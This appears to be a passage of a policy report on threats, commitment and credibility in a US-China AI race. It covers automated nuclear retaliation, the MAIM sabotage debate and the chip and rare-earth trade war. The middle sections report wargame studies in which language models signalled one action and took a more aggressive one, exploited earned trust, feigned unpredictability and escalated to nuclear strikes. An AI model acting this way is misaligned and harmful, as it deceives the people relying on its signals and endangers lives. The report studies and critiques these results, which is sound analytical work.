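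In the first experiment, in September 2023, 800 members of the public each read the basic version and one of the explicit threats. In October 2024, 117 Members of Parliament (MPs) read all three versions. The table shows how automation changed their answers, compared with an explicit threat under Putin's control.

| | 800 members of the public | 117 MPs |
|---|---|---|
| **Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat** | 12.3 points higher | No clear difference (39.1% against 38.5%) |
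| **Willingness to defy the threat** | Strong opposition to defying it rose from 10.9% to 20% | Support for defying it fell by about 9 points |
| **Perceived chance of a nuclear accident** | Over 13 points higher | No clear difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

Another experiment, with about 1,060 members of the public, left out the statement that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. Automation still made the threat more believable, but its effect on people's willingness to defy the threat could have been due to chance.

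Automation made the MPs less willing to defy the threat but, puzzlingly, did not make them think Russia was more likely to carry it out. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters. The effect may also be smaller than it looks. It was 0.18 points on a seven-point scale, the sample was small, and the statistical test was one-sided.

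Making the threat explicit had a more consistent effect than automating it. In the first experiment, after the vague warning, 35% of participants thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon, compared with 56% after an explicit threat of either kind. A government could therefore gain much of the credibility it wants by making its threat explicit and leaving a person in charge.

The experiments also left out a large part of the problem, because participants read that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed that the automated system was switched on. A real rival would have to confirm this for itself, and would also want to know whether anyone could switch the system off.

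### The price of false alarms

An automated threat can make a rival yield and still leave its owner worse off. Suppose an American machine always makes China yield, but a false alarm sets it off anyway in a fraction *s* of disputes. With the payoffs in the running example, the United States can expect 1(1 − *s*) − 10*s*, or 1 − 11*s*. It would get −0.1 in the mixed equilibrium without the machine, so the machine is worth having only if *s* is below 10%. The machine has to be more reliable when a collision would be worse. If each side would lose 1,000 points in a collision, *s* must be below 0.1%.

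A machine's reliability is hard to prove because there has been no nuclear war between two nuclear-armed states for it to learn from. Schwartz and Horowitz describe a Soviet computer program called VRYAN, which estimated the risk of an American first strike. Soviet officials fed it selected data that tended to confirm their fears of the United States. Its biased results contributed to a scare in 1983, when Soviet nuclear forces went on higher alert during a NATO exercise.

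The risk of a false launch also accumulates for as long as a machine is switched on. If the risk is 1% each year, the chance of at least one false launch over 20 years is about 18%.

### Can software bind its owner?

A commitment device must be visible and hard to reverse, but governments can change software easily and outsiders can rarely see it. A government that can update its retaliation program can also disable it. It could try to prevent this by sealing the hardware and destroying the access codes, but then its engineers could not correct a fault, so strengthening the commitment would also make errors more dangerous.

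To verify an automated retaliation system, a rival would need to inspect its code and sensors and make sure that the owner did not replace the program afterwards. But the inspection might teach the rival how to fool the sensors, stay just below the threshold for retaliation or disable the system. In war games that Schwartz and Horowitz cite, many players who could exploit a cyber weakness in their opponent's nuclear command system did so. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of groups with such an advantage launched a nuclear attack. Allowing inspection could therefore make an attack more likely.

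The machine can make a rival yield even if the rival isn't certain that it works. In the running example, China should yield once it sees more than about an 18% chance that an American machine is switched on and nobody will stop it, the same threshold as for a leader who might be mad. The danger is that the machine does bind its owner but the rival dismisses it as a bluff and presses on, so both sides collide.

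Promises of human control make a threat of automated retaliation harder to believe. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) counts seven nuclear-armed states, including the United States, China and Russia, that have said in some form that humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons. If one of these governments announced an automatic system, it would have to convince its rivals that it had broken that public promise so that it could carry out its threat to retaliate.

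AI can influence a crisis even if it cannot launch weapons. Officials may ask a language model to interpret a rival's threat or list possible responses, so it matters how these models bargain.

### Language models in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of fictional nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One country had the larger nuclear arsenal and the other had the larger army.

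On each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. Each then wrote a signal stating its intended action and separately chose an actual action, which could differ from the signal. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the opponent's capital. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not the scores Payne gave them, which included 0 for returning to the starting positions, 100 for all-out conventional war, 450 for a limited nuclear strike and 1,000 for strategic nuclear war.

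The side that acted more aggressively gained territory, and a lead of five points won the game. Nuclear-level actions also had a 5–15% chance of accidentally becoming more extreme, and only the side that took the action knew it was an accident.

This is how often each model did what it had signalled, counting an action as a match if its score was within 50 points of the signal.

| Model | Average gap | Milder than signalled | Matched | More aggressive than signalled |
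|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −8 | 14.8% | 75.3% | 9.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +27 | 10.5% | 71.7% | 17.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +14 | 25.8% | 50.0% | 24.2% |

The 50-point margin is generous for conventional actions and strict for nuclear ones. If a model signalled border incursions (50) and then attacked deep inside enemy territory (90), its action counted as matching its signal. Signalling a nuclear test (250) but instead threatening the opponent's forces with nuclear weapons (350) counted as a mismatch.

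Claude's actions below 200 matched its signals 84% of the time, but 70% of those between 200 and 500 went further than it had signalled. Payne interprets this as a strategy of earning trust while little was at stake and exploiting it later. The scoring probably explains part of the pattern, and so does grouping the results by the action taken, because more of the possible signals are milder than an extreme action than are milder than a moderate one.

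Gemini cultivated a reputation for unpredictability, which it described as "a tool, not just a trait". It won only four of its 12 games against the other models, and human leaders who have tried the madman strategy have also done poorly. Its remarks may partly reflect the role it was playing, because the instructions described one of the two leaders as unpredictable.

### Did threats work?

The models' threats usually failed to make opponents de-escalate. Payne identified 285 conditional threats, in which a model said what it would do if its opponent took a certain step. Opponents de-escalated on the next turn after 27% of them. After actions scoring 450 or more, opponents de-escalated in only four of 28 cases.

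Payne concludes that threats more often provoked counter-escalation than compliance. But the 73% of threats not followed by compliance include cases in which the opponent carried on as before. Payne also does not compare these results with turns on which nobody made a threat, so the figures cannot show whether threats made de-escalation more or less likely. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the threats and often failed to act on them, which gave its opponents good reason to ignore them.

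Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture of restraint to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them in any game. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting positions, which accounted for 6.9% of choices.

A threat cannot win a game of Chicken against an opponent that never yields. The rules may have discouraged yielding, because a side that held back lost territory to a more aggressive one. Payne also did not tell the models how to weigh nuclear war against winning, and a player that gave most weight to territory would have been in something closer to a Prisoner's Dilemma than to Chicken.

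The timing of signals was also unrealistic. Each model received its opponent's signal only on the following turn, together with the action the opponent had taken. A signal could therefore affect the sender's reputation, but the receiver had no chance to yield before the sender acted.

### Does credibility speed up conflict?

Payne also reports that high mutual credibility accelerated conflict. The evidence comes from the games in which each model played itself.

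| Game | Credibility of each side | First nuclear action | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude against Claude | High | Turn 4 | 7 turns |
| GPT-5.2 against GPT-5.2 | High | Turn 6 | 40 turns |
| Gemini against Gemini | Low | Turn 1 | 9 turns |

Only the game between two copies of Claude supports the claim. The two copies of GPT-5.2 were also highly credible, but they played to the 40-turn limit and never went beyond saying that nuclear weapons were under consideration. The two copies of Gemini, which had little credibility, reached the nuclear level sooner than either of the other pairs.

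A better explanation is that the effect of a side's credibility depends on what its opponents believe it is willing to do. When GPT-5.2 was known for restraint, its opponents exploited it, as a rival would in a game of Chicken.

### What changed under a deadline

Nine games had no deadline except the 40-turn maximum. The other 12 had deadlines of between 12 and 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won. The table excludes games in which a model played itself.

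| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 changed the most. Its median peak score in a game rose from 175 (moving tactical nuclear weapons forward) to 900 (in the range of threats to destroy cities). In one game with a 20-turn deadline, it had repeatedly signalled stronger action than it took, and Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would not go beyond conventional war. On turn 19, GPT-5.2 ordered several tactical nuclear strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets". The accident rule then escalated the strikes to strategic nuclear war.

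The reputation GPT-5.2 earned when there was always another turn was a poor guide to how it would act when the number of turns was limited. A government's record may likewise be a poor guide to how it will act in an AI race that ends in one decisive contest.

Time pressure may not have been the only cause. The scenarios with deadlines also had more alarming stories. In one, the side that struck first would probably survive, and in another, defeat would mean prison or execution for the country's leaders. Payne acknowledges that the effects of the deadline and the story cannot be fully separated. To separate them, an experimenter would have to run the same story with and without a deadline.

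The tournament also had only 21 games, so another one could produce quite different results. No people played the same game, so the results cannot show whether the models were more aggressive than human leaders would have been. Newer models have since replaced all three.

### Other crisis tests

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of Payne's tournament by late 2026. The closest later test is by Jensen and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, and the company Scale AI. They produced 9,514 questions by varying the country and wording in 151 multiple-choice scenarios about nuclear policy. They then asked each of eight models, including GPT-5.2 and newer versions of Claude and Gemini, every question five times.

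In the crisis scenarios, the models threatened to use nuclear weapons in 8–22% of answers, depending on the model, and chose to use them in less than 2%. In Payne's simulation, by contrast, 95% of games included an action scoring 450 or more.

These figures measure different things. Games in the simulation averaged about 31 decisions across both sides. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include at least one. The 95% figure also counts threats against cities, because they score more than 450, so some of those games may not have included a nuclear strike. Even so, the models seem to have been more aggressive in the simulation, where they had an opponent to beat.

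The models' answers also varied between attempts. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis questions, and for 24% a model chose a nuclear option on some attempts and a non-nuclear option on others. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, though some of this difference may reflect the countries' real policies.

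Only a few studies compare models with people. Jensen and colleagues describe one by Max Lamparth and others, a simulated conflict between the United States and China in which language models could be more aggressive than national security experts. The simulation had no nuclear options. Jensen and colleagues also cite a study in which some models recommended a nuclear strike much less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English.

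A model whose choices change with small differences in wording, or vary even when the prompt is identical, would make a poor commitment device, because a rival would have less reason to think that yielding will keep it safe. A leader who seems mad on every issue makes a poor bargainer for the same reason.

### Less time to step back

A threat can succeed only if the other side has time to notice it, understand it and comply. During the Cuban missile crisis, American officials had planned to bomb any missile site that shot down a U-2 spy plane. When a Soviet crew shot one down without permission from Moscow, President Kennedy held back, but a machine programmed with the American plan would have bombed the site.

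Automated systems can also react to one another faster than people can intervene. Schwartz and Horowitz give the example of the 2010 "flash crash", when automated trading wiped about $1 trillion off the stock market within minutes. The market recovered, but nobody could reverse a nuclear strike.

Speed also removes the pauses that make brinkmanship less dangerous. In the earlier example of a crisis that grew riskier step by step, China could yield because it had time to decide after each step. If automated systems took all the steps within a few seconds, neither government would have time to yield.

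AI could sometimes give leaders more time to decide. Better early-warning systems might detect an attack sooner and raise fewer false alarms. But officials may come to trust a machine too much to question its warnings the way Stanislav Petrov questioned a false alarm in 1983.

A built-in delay before automatic retaliation would give both sides a chance to correct a mistake. It would also let the owner cancel the retaliation, which makes the threat less binding, and give the rival time to disable the system. Whether a government can accept those drawbacks depends on what it is threatening. An automatic rule that suspended chip exports would hurt a rival almost as much if it took effect after a week, so officials could use that time to check the facts. A system that retaliated against a cyberattack might have only minutes before the attack disabled it, which may be too little time to find out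 who was responsible.

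## Threats to sabotage a rival's AI project

A government that cannot persuade its rival to slow down could threaten to sabotage the rival's AI project before it succeeds. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that this threat could prevent a war over AI. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike.

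A state that builds superintelligence alone could lose control of it or use it to dominate everyone else, so its rivals would rather sabotage the project than wait. A state that expects sabotage has less reason to pursue such a project, and the resulting stalemate postpones superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat already exists and requires no treaty as long as governments recognise their situation. They expect the stalemate to be temporary and want states to use it to develop ways to verify each other's restraint.

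"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a ladder of responses to a rival's AI project, which starts with spying and rises through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and strikes on data centres to attacks on targets unrelated to AI. The paper recommends that both sides know the ladder in advance, so that neither mistakes a limited act for the start of a war. It also recommends building large data centres far from cities.

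The threat deters a bid for dominance only if five things are true:

1. Rivals can see the project in time.
2. They can stop it.
3. They would accept the retaliation.
4. The state that is considering the bid believes all this.
5. It also believes that rivals will leave it alone if it holds back.

### Can rivals see the project in time?

One of the main criticisms appeared in AI Frontiers, a magazine Hendrycks edits. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold points out that spies can count chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost much less to develop than leading American ones, and senior American officials said it had surprised them. Spies would also have to watch many laboratories at once, and Arnold expects Chinese ones to be harder to infiltrate than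 American ones.

Even fairly good intelligence would produce many false alarms if real bids for dominance are rare. Suppose 5% of a rival's largest projects are real bids. Spies recognise 90% of these but also mistake 10% of ordinary projects for bids. When they raise the alarm, the chance they are right is 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.095), or about 32%.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence more dangerous, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. That is true, but a policy of early sabotage makes each mistake more harmful. A government without such a policy might respond to a false alarm by protesting or speeding up its own work.

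Spies also need to know what to look for. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a red line at "intelligence recursion", meaning AI systems doing AI research entirely by themselves. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) objects that this leaves almost no margin for error. Developers automate their research gradually, so no single step clearly crosses the line. A model can also gain abilities after its initial training that its developers did not foresee.

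How much warning a rival would get depends on how long the recursion takes. David Abecassis argued that it might take days or weeks, and Hendrycks and Khoja replied that most projections put it at months to years. Nobody has observed a full recursion, so neither estimate has much evidence behind it. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Rivals could monitor those more easily, but the world would have to wait longer for some of the benefits of advanced AI.

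### Can sabotage stop it?

MIRI expects sabotage to delay a project rather than end it. Developers monitor training closely and can restore an earlier saved version. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. MIRI also reports that in tabletop exercises the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other and kept building AI. It concedes the sample is small, and such exercises depend heavily on the organisers' assumptions.

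Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are fragile because the largest data centres are hard to put underground, security at most laboratories is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Missiles can reach data centres, and Iran has already hit some of Amazon's, according to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*. But stopping a country that has many data centres and several competing developers would be much harder than damaging a few buildings.

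A delay matters most when the race is close. If China is six months behind the United States, sabotage that delays the American project by three months leaves the United States ahead, but a nine-month delay puts China in the lead. The United States then has the same reason to sabotage China.

Whether the threat of sabotage deters a state from pursuing an AI project depends on what the state stands to lose. Suppose success is worth 10 to the state and the project costs 1. If sabotage destroys only the project, the attempt is still worthwhile unless sabotage works more than 90% of the time. If successful sabotage also inflicts wider damage worth 5, the threshold falls to 60%. MIRI concludes that an effective threat would probably have to include attacks on targets outside AI, which carry a greater risk of war. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, add that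 a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so on that view it might as well try.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would be useful even against a state that pursued its project anyway. That state would have to spend money on protection, which would slow it down, and it might avoid the riskiest methods if rivals threatened those most strongly. This is plausible, but weaker than the original claim that a state must assume its rivals will disable its project before it is nearly complete.

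### Would rivals accept the retaliation?

The state that is building superintelligence can make threats too. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, note that a 2018 American review of nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

Suppose American dominance would cost China 30 points, and American retaliation would follow any sabotage and cost China 10.

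| Chance that sabotage works | China should attack if the chance of American dominance is above |
|---|---|
| 100% | 33% |
| 50% | 67% |
| Below 33% | Never |

An alarm that is right 32% of the time would not quite justify an attack, even if sabotage always worked.

Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM depends neither on retaliation nor on anyone knowing who carried out the sabotage, because the project is disabled either way. But Wildeford and Delaney are asking what the saboteur stands to lose, which does depend on whether the victim can identify it. If the United States had only a 30% chance of tracing an attack to China, China's expected loss from retaliation would fall from 10 to 3. If sabotage were also certain to work, China should attack whenever the chance of American dominance was above 10%. Covert sabotage is therefore much easier to threaten credibly than an air strike, and much more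 tempting after a false alarm.

Retaliation in kind may not deter a state that is losing the race, because if both countries' projects are destroyed, the leader has lost more. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a 2025 collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Karl Mueller of RAND compares this to trading a rook for the opponent's queen. Mueller also suggests that China might not want to stop an American project. It could let the Americans do the expensive work, steal the results and try to put them to better use. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, one of MAIM's defenders described theft as arguably a form of sabotage too, because it narrows the gap between the two sides.

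In the same collection, Fearon questions whether the danger is as great as MAIM assumes. He argues that even a state with a huge lead in AI could not count on destroying all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once, because it could never rehearse the attack realistically and the rival could use decoys, move its weapons or find other ways to deliver them. If China agreed with him, and put its loss from American dominance at 10 points or less, it would never gain from sabotage that was certain to bring retaliation.

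Whether a state attacks a rival's AI programme may depend more on what its leaders believe about AI than on whether they are right. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash set out the variables that could lead to such an attack. The newsletter Import AI sums up their answer to whether the race makes war more likely as "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". Warning governments about superintelligence could therefore make an attack more likely, even if the warning is meant to encourage caution.

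### Would the target believe it?

A threat of sabotage has an advantage over most threats in this field because the side making it may want to carry it out. If it does, the threat is closer to what Schelling called a warning, and the government only has to convince its rival that it fears the project. An American president who says that whoever wins the AI race wins overall gives China some reason to think he would act to avoid losing.

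The safest methods of sabotage are poor signals. The victim learns nothing about the saboteur's resolve if covert sabotage looks like an ordinary fault, and a saboteur that proves it can get in also reveals which weakness to repair. A missile strike would be unmistakable, but it is the threat a rival is most likely to dismiss as a bluff. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to be common knowledge, but they do not explain how governments could achieve this while keeping their methods secret.

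Hendrycks and Khoja do not think a threat needs precise limits. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested exactly where that limit is. This example supports their view less than it seems to, because rivals may have left the American power grid alone for other reasons. Everybody also notices a blackout, whereas a laboratory can automate its research without any visible change.

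The target can also make a commitment. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative in which the United States hardens and hides its projects and commits in advance to massive retaliation. If China had meanwhile committed to sabotage and both countries kept their commitments, China's sabotage would trigger that retaliation.

### Would holding back bring safety?

Pauly's assurance dilemma applies here too, because a state has little reason to hold back if rivals may sabotage its work anyway. They might attack a harmless project by mistake, or because covert sabotage takes few resources and slows a competitor. The risk of a mistaken attack grows with the number of rivals, since under MAIM any of them may act on its own judgement. If four states each had an independent 5% chance per year of wrongly attacking, a harmless project would face about a 19% chance of at least one attack each year.

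Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections to separate dangerous projects from ordinary services. An AI system might eventually examine a data centre and report only whether it was complying, without revealing its secrets. MIRI considers this circular, because states need the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections but need inspections to know when the threat applies. Hendrycks and Khoja would start with spying and rough limits, then refine both through talks. That could solve the problem, but the most dangerous mistakes would come at the beginning, when governments know least about each other's projects.

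Openness also carries risks unrelated to superintelligence. Inspectors and spies who can judge how advanced a project is may also be able to steal from it. Mueller notes that either country might attack the other's AI facilities in a war over something else, such as Taiwan. A government that left its data centres exposed to reassure its rival would have to accept that risk.

### Preventing and avenging

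MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence in name more than in structure.

| | Nuclear retaliation | Sabotage of an AI project |
|---|---|---|
| **Purpose** | To punish an attack that has happened | To stop a project before it succeeds |
| **If the response comes late** | It is still ruinous | It may achieve nothing |
| **If a state hides or hardens what it has** | Its own threat to retaliate becomes stronger | Its rival's threat of sabotage becomes weaker |

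Hiding nuclear missiles in submarines stabilises deterrence because it makes a first strike pointless, but hiding an AI project undermines MAIM, which depends on projects being vulnerable to sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore compare hardened data centres to missile defences, which the superpowers agreed to limit in 1972, and recommend a similar understanding for AI. They estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and that total spending could reach several hundred billion dollars. A rival would have years to notice the construction and interfere with it.

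These estimates apply to projects that need very large data centres. If developers learn to train powerful systems with fewer chips, or to spread the work over many sites, mutual vulnerability will be harder to preserve. Mueller adds that private companies own most American data centres, so the government could not easily make them vulnerable.

Hendrycks and Khoja consider the comparison with nuclear weapons unhelpful and prefer one with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. However, Iran has no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so success against it would be weak evidence of whether the United States or China would dare to do the same to the other.

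### A reputation for acting early

A state could make its threat more believable by sabotaging the first few projects that worried it. Hendrycks and Khoja say that early escalation can itself show a rival that it has crossed a line. The chain-store model partly supports them, since a defender that lets one challenge pass invites more. But the defender in that model can see each competitor enter the market, and a laboratory can conceal at least part of its work. Arnold expects states to spread false information that makes their progress look slower than it is. A developer that feared sabotage might also hurry through the most dangerous stage of research and spend less time on safety.

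Arnold warns of a spiral in which each side attacks because it expects the other to attack. In a nuclear crisis, a first strike might destroy some of the weapons that would otherwise hit the attacker. An attack on a rival's data centres offers much less protection, because the rival still has its missiles and hackers. Fear of sabotage alone is therefore a weak reason to strike first. The reason would be stronger if the rival needed the AI systems in those data centres to carry out its own attack, or if the first strike also targeted its missiles and hackers. Mueller lists attacks on a rival's offensive capabilities among a state's options and warns that they could start a major war.

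A reputation for sabotaging rivals early would probably stabilize the race only if states could not hide a bid for dominance and could easily prove that they were not making one. Without reliable inspections, it would more likely lead states to hide their AI projects.

### From essays to policy research

Most of the early debate was about China sabotaging an American project. In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI*, in which the former White House official Jacob Stokes discusses what the United States might do if China were about to reach AGI first. According to TechRadar, the options include sabotage through infiltration or cyberattack, which Stokes thinks might not provoke large-scale retaliation, and bombing data centres, which he calls the most dangerous.

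*Military strikes on China's data centers?*, an editorial in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, called the CNAS think tank's proposal a "dangerous delusion" and said China would not let it succeed. Neither the proposal nor the editorial commits a government to anything, but the editorial stressed how many people move between CNAS and government, and suggested that the proposal might one day become policy. A think tank can thus give Beijing a reason to hide or disperse its data centres without making an American threat any more credible.

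Researchers at RAND have proposed relying on resilience instead of sabotage threats. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend making the AI industry better able to survive an attack, so that a rival has less to gain from launching one. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance. Unlike MAIM, resilience would limit the damage from a false alarm. But it would also protect a real bid for dominance, which gives a rival that fears such a bid a stronger reason to race.

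## Economic threats over chips and rare earths

The United States and China have carried out economic threats against each other, but threats to sabotage AI projects have mostly not been carried out. From April 2025, both countries used tariffs and controls on chips and minerals, sometimes following through on their threats and sometimes backing down. This dispute is the closest thing to a real test of commitment and reputation in the AI race, though much of it concerned ordinary trade.

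### What each side can withhold

The United States can tax Chinese goods and restrict the sale of advanced chips. China's strongest counter is its control of rare earths, metals used in the magnets inside cars, drones and guided missiles. The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026) cites International Energy Agency figures for 2024, when China mined 60% of the world's magnet rare earths and refined 91%.

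All these measures also hurt the side that uses them. Tariffs raise American prices, and chip controls take customers away from American companies. According to Lawfare, a website on law and national security, Chinese orders made up more than 20% of sales at Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm in 2022. When China withholds minerals, its exporters lose sales and foreign buyers have more reason to build mines and refineries elsewhere.

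### From tariffs to the Busan truce

In April 2025 Trump raised tariffs on China until some reached 145%, according to The Standard's *China warns of 'necessary measures' after new US tariffs* (2026). China raised its own tariffs and put export controls on seven rare earths. In May the two governments agreed in Geneva to postpone tariff increases that threatened to paralyse much of their trade. Both acted at the same time, but China could still slow mineral shipments by delaying licences.

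In April the Trump administration told Nvidia it would block exports of the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Trump reversed the decision that summer after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied him directly. Izvestia, a Ukrainian news site summarising a Financial Times report, says the Commerce Department also had orders to avoid harsh measures against China because Trump wanted to meet Xi Jinping before the end of the year. The administration later let Nvidia and AMD sell such chips to China in return for a 15% payment to the US government, according to a Lawfare podcast.

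The two governments disagreed about whether the H20 decision was part of a bargain. An opinion article in Bongshomoy, a Bengali-language news site, says that some American officials described the decision as part of a truce under which China resumed rare-earth exports, while Beijing called it a unilateral concession.

The next round began in September 2025, when the United States extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. In October China responded with much broader controls on rare earths, and added controls on industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology. Trump then threatened an extra 100% tariff from 1 November, which would have returned tariffs to the levels both sides had retreated from in May. He never imposed it, and at the end of October he and Xi agreed in Busan, South Korea, to a one-year truce.

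CNA reports that both sides shelved their newest measures at Busan. They also suspended 24% tariffs on each other's goods while keeping 10%, according to The Business Times' *China extends pause on 24% US tariffs to January, keeps 10% rate*, and China promised to buy American soybeans. China shelved controls that were only weeks old in exchange for the US shelving the rule that had provoked them. A government can gain a good deal by trading away a new measure, provided its rival believes it would otherwise keep the measure in place.

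### The H200 offer

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a more powerful chip than the H20. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) attributed the change to fear of trade disruption and argued that the United States got little in return.

China then largely declined the offer. Tech Trenches' *Why the US Wants an AI Deal With China*, a personal newsletter, gives the most detailed account. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but Nvidia had shipped none. Beijing had told companies to pause their orders and use Chinese chips. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* mentions reported orders for more than 2 million before the pause. In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders", according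 to a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

A threat to cut off H200 chips has little force against a government that discourages its own companies from buying them. China gave up computing power in the short run, which weakened a future American threat and helped its own chipmakers. Discouraging purchases could also be a costly signal of resolve, but a government that cared only about its domestic industry might have done the same.

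China still partly depends on American chips, and GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* cites continued smuggling as evidence. Stopping the smuggling, or cutting off access to the foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent the best chips, would therefore hurt China more than withdrawing the H200.

### Late 2026

The US Supreme Court struck down most of Trump's tariffs in February 2026. He began to replace them under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which requires an investigation first. In July the United States announced duties of 12.5% on Chinese goods over forced labour. China condemned the duties but did not retaliate (Xu, 2026, *China condemns US over new Section 301 tariffs*).

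The Busan truce was due to expire on 10 November. On 23 September Bessent announced an extension to 10 January 2027 and said China was on track with soybeans but behind on other farm purchases, according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). In early November he and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, urged China to deliver the rare earths and farm purchases it had promised. The chip rule followed on 16 November. China then threatened countermeasures but had not carried them out by the end of the month.

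On 25 November the United States proposed raising the new tariffs on China to 20%, and warned that the rate could reach 40% if talks collapsed. Business Standard's *Trump seeks to keep leverage over Xi with 40% China tariff threat* reports that Washington did not specify what would trigger the higher rate, though an unnamed official mentioned failure to comply with the Busan deal. Without a clear trigger, Washington has room to back out and Beijing cannot be sure how much it has to deliver.

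This was the position at the end of November.

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| China's wider rare-earth controls of October 2025 | On hold until 10 January 2027 |
| China's extra 24% tariff on American goods | On hold until 10 January 2027 |
| China's ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to American buyers | On hold until 27 January 2027 |
| China's general licensing rules and its ban on mineral exports to the US military | In force |
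| American chip rule of 16 November | In force |
| New American tariffs on China | 20% proposed, 40% threatened |

Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) quotes Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, who stresses that China extended a suspension and did not abolish its controls. If Beijing does nothing, the mineral ban returns on 28 January. Because carrying out the threat requires only inaction, an expiry date acts as a weak commitment device. It gets weaker with each renewal, as the other side comes to expect another. A ChinaFile contributor made a similar criticism of Trump's repeated 90-day tariff pauses, saying they were losing their credibility as leverage.

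### Did unpredictability win concessions?

The best evidence that unpredictability works in bargaining is the threat of a 100% tariff. Within three weeks, China agreed to pause its new mineral controls and buy American soybeans. But it had only just introduced the controls and had been boycotting the soybeans, so much of its concession was to end its own retaliation.

China has also delivered less than it promised. In November 2026 its rare-earth shipments were still far below their level before the trade war escalated, according to Head Topics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit*. The United States had worse access to these vital materials than in early 2025.

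Trump gained some Chinese acceptance of higher tariffs. Greer said that Beijing understood there would be "some level of tariffs", and Business Standard reports that China had earlier indicated it could accept about 20%. This is hard to credit to unpredictability, though, because the threats had become routine. Dan Wang of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, told AFP that new American measures had become "a pattern before every major top leader summit".

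### Did American retreats teach Beijing to hold firm?

According to GZERO Media, Trump backed down in 2025 because Chinese retaliation was massive and effective. By October, Beijing had seen him postpone tariffs and allow sales of the H20 chip. If Beijing concluded that he would back down again, it had good reason to answer the subsidiaries rule with sweeping controls that month.

But China had already retaliated in April, before any of those retreats. The Standard's *Trump's new tariffs aim to prise global trade from China's grip* describes it as the only country that fought back with full force. If China were convinced that Washington always gives way, it should also have retaliated against the July duties or the November chip rule, but it did not.

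Perhaps China saw no need to retaliate. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* quotes the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, who thinks Beijing tried to preserve its relationship with Trump because it saw him as its best protection against officials who wanted tighter controls. The Straits Times reports that Xi also wants stable relations before a Communist Party congress in 2027. A more damaging measure might provoke a different response. An analyst quoted by CNA thinks China would treat a bill before the US Congress to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment as a red line.

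### Did costs decide?

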